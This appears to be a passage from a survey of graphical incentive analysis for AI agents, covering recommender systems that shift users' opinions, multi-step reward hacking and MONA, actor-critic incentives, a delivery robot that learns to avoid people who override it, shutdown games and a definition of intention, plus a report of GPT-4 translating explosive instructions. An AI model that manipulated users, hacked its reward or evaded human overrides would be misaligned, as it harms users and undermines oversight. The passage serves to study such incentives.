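A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, both sides of the comparison are 0.5 and the mouse has no incentive to control its own position, even though the graph still contains the path. The criteria also don't measure how strong an incentive is. They are most useful when a path is missing, because then no choice of numbers can produce the incentive.

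The differences between the properties matter in practice. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In the example, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and gender doesn't affect grades. Race has no value of information, because the predictor already sees the school. But the predictor has a response incentive on race, and the paper proves that this makes every optimal policy counterfactually unfair, meaning that some students would have received a different prediction if their race had been different.

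Removing the school from the predictor's inputs reverses both results. The predictions no longer respond to race, but they would be more accurate if the inputs included a student's race. A designer who asked only whether including race would improve the system's accuracy would misjudge its fairness in both cases.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in a later online post that a response incentive concerns changes to X that the agent's policy doesn't adapt to. In the terms used here, these are post-policy interventions. For example, a mouse that follows its nose responds when a piece of cheese is moved once, without changing its decision rule. Mechanism edges represent changes in the rule itself, and none of the four criteria uses them.

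### The recommender system

A recommender system chooses posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Everitt and colleagues draw the user's original opinions as a cause of both the user's later opinions and a model of the original opinions, which the system sees. The posts also affect the later opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the later opinions.

The path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks gives the system an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably.

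Everitt and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the system gets utility from predicted clicks instead of real ones. The prediction depends only on the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow runs from the influenced opinions to the new utility, so there is no longer a path from the posts to utility through those opinions. They conclude that the system has no incentive to shift users' opinions.

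Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Developers commonly fit a click model to past data from users whose opinions had already shifted in response to what they were shown, so the data reflect how easily opinions shift. If people became harder to influence, the data would change, the refitted model would make different predictions, and the system would learn a different policy. In the mechanised graph, one edge runs from the mechanism of influenced opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another runs from the mechanism of predicted clicks to the system's decision rule.

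The first of these edges isn't terminal, because developers would refit the model even if nothing depended on its predictions. So the system fails the extra condition in Theorem 3, and the game graph loses the edge.

Some invented numbers show what the missing edge does. Suppose extreme posts shift a user's opinions with probability 0.6. Shifted users click on extreme posts with probability 0.9 and other users with probability 0.4. Neutral posts shift nobody, and everyone clicks on them with probability 0.5. Extreme posts then earn

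(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.70

clicks on average, which beats 0.5. If the probability of a shift falls to 0.1, they earn only 0.45, and neutral posts do better. The change comes at a probability of 0.2. How the system reacts depends on its click model:

| Click model | Predicted clicks on extreme posts when 60% shift | System shows | Predicted clicks when 10% shift | System shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
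| refitted to current user data | 0.70 | extreme | 0.45 | neutral |
| fitted when 60% shifted, then frozen | 0.70 | extreme | 0.70 | extreme |
| fitted only to users whose opinions haven't shifted | 0.40 | neutral | 0.40 | neutral |

With the refitted model, the system shows extreme posts when they are good at changing people's minds and stops when they aren't. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, since the system adapts to how its recommendations affect people.

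Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in the original paper. They warned that the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, and suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. The third row of the table describes this system, and the verdict of no incentive is correct for it. But all three systems have the same game graph, so readers can't tell from the graph which one the designers built.

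The second row shows the risk of relying on adaptation alone. The frozen model doesn't respond to later changes in how users react, so an experimenter who tested it after the freeze would find no sign that it was trying to influence anyone, even though it would still show extreme posts to everybody. The developers' fitting process did the adapting earlier, much as a thermostat's designers do for the thermostat.

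Taken literally, the criterion hasn't failed in any of these cases. Once a click model is in place, shifting a particular user's opinions doesn't raise the system's utility, because the model's prediction doesn't depend on what the user now thinks. The system therefore has no instrumental control incentive in the sense that Everitt and colleagues define. But the lack of this incentive doesn't rule out a policy that works by shifting opinions.

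### When to trust a graphical verdict

Kenton and colleagues generalise from the recommender example that graphical incentive analysis should be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. This means the mechanisms of chance and utility variables must stay the same when something else in the system changes.

They add that this is often a reasonable assumption, because causal modellers commonly treat mechanisms as independent anyway. The assumption seems less safe in machine learning, where reward models, user models and simulators are all fitted to data, so their mechanisms respond to whatever produced the data. A designer can check for this by asking, for each chance and utility node, who would update it if another part of the system began to behave differently.

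In the online post by Everitt and colleagues, the single-decision criteria apply when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention in question. This version of the condition is more permissive in one respect. Suppose a farmer chooses a crop beside the river whose channel deepens as rainfall increases. The mechanism for river level responds to the mechanism for rainfall, so the diagram breaks the first rule. But the channel doesn't change when the farmer gets a better forecast, so we can still work out what the forecast is worth.

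The second wording is also stricter because it covers other agents' decision rules. In the job market, only decision rules respond to anything, so the first wording is satisfied. But the workers may change their decision rule when the firm gets more information, and a calculation that holds their rule fixed can then give the wrong answer.

*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to its proposed training method for preventing multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent sets up an undeserved reward in advance. Under the proposed method, the agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, not for later rewards. By the path criterion, it has a control incentive on the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on anything after that. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward.

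The proof takes the approval mechanism as given. If developers fitted a model of approval to the outcomes of earlier episodes, approval would depend on the later states after all, through a mechanism edge that the diagram doesn't show. The agent's policy could then respond to changes in those states, just as the recommender responds to changes in its users.

### The actor and the critic

In actor-critic learning, a modeller can overlook one of the agents. Q is the critic's list of estimates, A is the actor's action, S is the state and R is the reward. The actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)².

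In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised an objection to incentive analysis in a private exchange that Kenton and colleagues report. It seems just as reasonable to treat the actor as machinery that follows advice, and to draw its action as a chance node. The critic is then the only agent, and its decision affects its utility only through Y. The state and the reward aren't on that path, so by the criterion the system has no incentive to influence either, even though people train such systems to influence both.

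Algorithms 1 and 2 would prevent the mistake. The actor's rule responds to the mechanism of Y even apart from Y's effects on other variables, so the actor's action is labelled a decision and the diagram has two agents. However, this only shows that the one-agent analysis didn't apply. Checking the agents one at a time doesn't help either. The two together behave as if they had the incentive, but neither has it alone, because the actor's utility doesn't depend on the state or the reward, and the critic can affect them only through the actor.

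Splitting the mouse into an actor and a critic illustrates this. The critic learns that going right is worth 0.70 and going left 0.30, so the actor goes right. When the cheese moves to the left, the estimates swap and the actor goes left. From the outside, the mouse still appears to adapt its behaviour to get the cheese, as it did before the split.

Kenton and colleagues get the expected result by leaving Q, Y and W out of the model. In this coarser diagram, a single agent chooses an action, the action affects the state, and the state affects the reward, which is now the utility. The path from the action to the utility includes both the state and the reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on each. Leaving variables out here reveals a goal that the detailed diagram had divided between two agents, although it can also hide an agent's real goal, as the thermometer example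 showed.

The actor's rule has to depend on the critic's rule if the actor doesn't see the critic's current estimates before it acts. An actor that sees them can always follow the rule "take the action with the highest estimate", whatever the critic's rule is. Kenton and colleagues write that a change in the state's mechanism reaches the actor's rule through the critic's rule. This implies that their actor doesn't see the estimates. Christiano's objection needs the same assumption.

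With an arrow from Q to A, there would be a path Q → A → S → R → W. Even the diagram with the critic as the only agent would then show an incentive for the critic to influence the state and the reward. It would not show that the critic does better with a predictable reward than with a high one. Suppose the mouse can also stay in the middle square, where there is never any cheese. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the mouse goes right, and the critic's average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the critic instead rates staying at 0 and both other moves at −1, the mouse stays and gets no cheese, as predicted, so the critic's error is 0.

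### Actions that people can override

Langlois and Everitt's diagram of overridden actions, with its arrow from the override to the policy, can also mislead someone analysing incentives. In Kenton and colleagues' version, each decision D affects the next state only through its child X, the action the system actually carries out. The decision rule responds to the mechanism of X, because an agent that ignored how overrides work would generally do worse.

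For example, suppose a delivery robot can use a short corridor or a long one. A delivery is worth 1 through the short corridor and 0.6 through the long one. People in the short corridor stop the robot with probability h, and a stopped delivery is worth 0. The short corridor is worth 1 − h on average, so the robot should use it only if h is below 0.4. If h rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and developers retrain the robot, it will always take the long corridor and earn 0.6.

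Someone who read the arrow from override to policy as an information edge would wrongly expect the robot to see an override coming, and so to take the short corridor when no override was coming and the long one otherwise. At h = 0.5 it would use each corridor half the time and earn 0.8. It would also have a response incentive on the override, which would reassure a designer who wants the robot to heed people, even though the real robot has learned to avoid the people who stop it.

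In the corrected diagram, the executed action is downstream of the decision, so the robot can't respond to it within the same round. The robot does have an instrumental control incentive on that action, because the path from the decision to utility runs through the action.

Whether an AI system will shut down when told to depends on more than its incentives at one decision. Carey's thesis studies shutdown games, a class of causal influence diagrams in which a human can tell the system to shut down. It shows that the system is guaranteed not to harm its overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

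### From incentives to intentions

An instrumental control incentive is about what optimal policies can gain by influencing a variable. It doesn't show that a particular system chose its policy for that reason. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by defining intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative to its chosen policy would have been just as good, had that alternative also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

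In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

Formally, take the agent's policy π, an alternative policy π′ and a set of variables Y. The agent's reasons include Y if

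E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set would do. The condition on smaller sets keeps out side effects such as the car. The full definition also fixes Y only in the circumstances where the agent's influence makes a difference, so that an agent doesn't count as intending what would have happened regardless.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility. The two can still differ once the model's probabilities and utilities are specified. In the earlier example of the recommender that earns real clicks, extreme posts have a 0.6 chance of shifting a user. If the system showed extreme posts but the user's opinions stayed as neutral posts would have left them, clicks would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, so the system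 has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

Now suppose 60% of users would shift their opinions whatever the system showed them. Neutral posts would still earn only 0.5, so the system would keep showing extreme ones. By the definition of intention, it therefore doesn't intend to shift anyone's opinions, at least if these are its only two options. This is odd, because the system would switch to neutral posts if extreme ones stopped shifting opinions. Guaranteeing an outcome is a different experiment from removing the agent's power to cause it, and here only the second changes the system's behaviour.

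The paper also gives a behavioural version of the definition, which doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. An experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain in utility. Kenton and colleagues make similar assumptions about best responses and ties.

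Ward and colleagues apply this version to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. One agent ran past a coin placed in front of it and carried on to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had the coin.

Language models are harder to test because the experimenter fixes an outcome by describing it in the prompt, and that description can also change what the model infers about the user. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous, but a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

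### Several decisions and several agents

The four criteria and the work on intention cover a single decision. The online post by Everitt and colleagues describes two ways to extend the analysis to more decisions. The first is to treat an agent's whole policy as a single decision, but this works only when there is one agent, and it doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. The second is to hold every decision rule fixed except one.

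For one agent with several decisions, the post reports a complete criterion for the value of information of chance nodes in diagrams with sufficient recall, where none of the agent's rules depend on each other in a circle. Carey's thesis goes beyond such diagrams. It shows that an observation can be useful in many graphs where the strongest existing criterion can't rule this out, which is a step towards a complete criterion. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates s-reachability for one-agent models, where it shows which of the agent's decisions rely on which others.

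When there are several agents, we can badly misjudge one agent's incentive by holding the others' decision rules fixed. In the job market example, if half of all workers are hard-working, a firm that couldn't see degrees would hire everyone and earn 0.5 on average. If we fix the worker's rule so that only hard workers study, a firm that sees degrees hires exactly those workers and earns 1.5 on average. By this calculation, seeing degrees is worth 1 to the firm.

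But once the firm hires only graduates, lazy workers gain 3 by going to university, so they go too. In all three kinds of equilibrium, the firm earns 0.5, the same as it would without seeing any degrees. In two of them, the firm's seeing degrees leaves the workers worse off. In other games, more information can lower the payoff of the agent that receives it, for instance because an adversary becomes more cautious.

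Hammond and colleagues apply the single-decision criteria to an assistance game by assuming that every action before the robot's last one has already been taken. The robot then has a response incentive on the human's preferences, because the human's latest action reveals something about them. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. A designer would hope for both incentives.

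However, the first result depends on what the human's actions mean. In the game with the gestures and the drinks, the robot has a response incentive in the equilibrium where the human and the robot share a code, but not in the one where the human gestures at random, even though the graph is the same in both.

For this reason, Hammond and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any of the game's rational outcomes. In the drinks game, the robot does. A cautious designer who wants the robot to respond would instead ask whether it has the incentive in all of them, and it does not. Answering either question requires solving the game, whereas the main attraction of the original criteria is that they need only the arrows.

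Anyone defining a criterion for several agents would also have to decide whether influence through a decision rule counts. Under the path criterion, the bus company has no incentive to control where the stall stands, even though a shrewd company writes its timetable for that purpose. Kenton and colleagues similarly want an incentive concept that captures the actor and critic's joint influence on the state and the reward.
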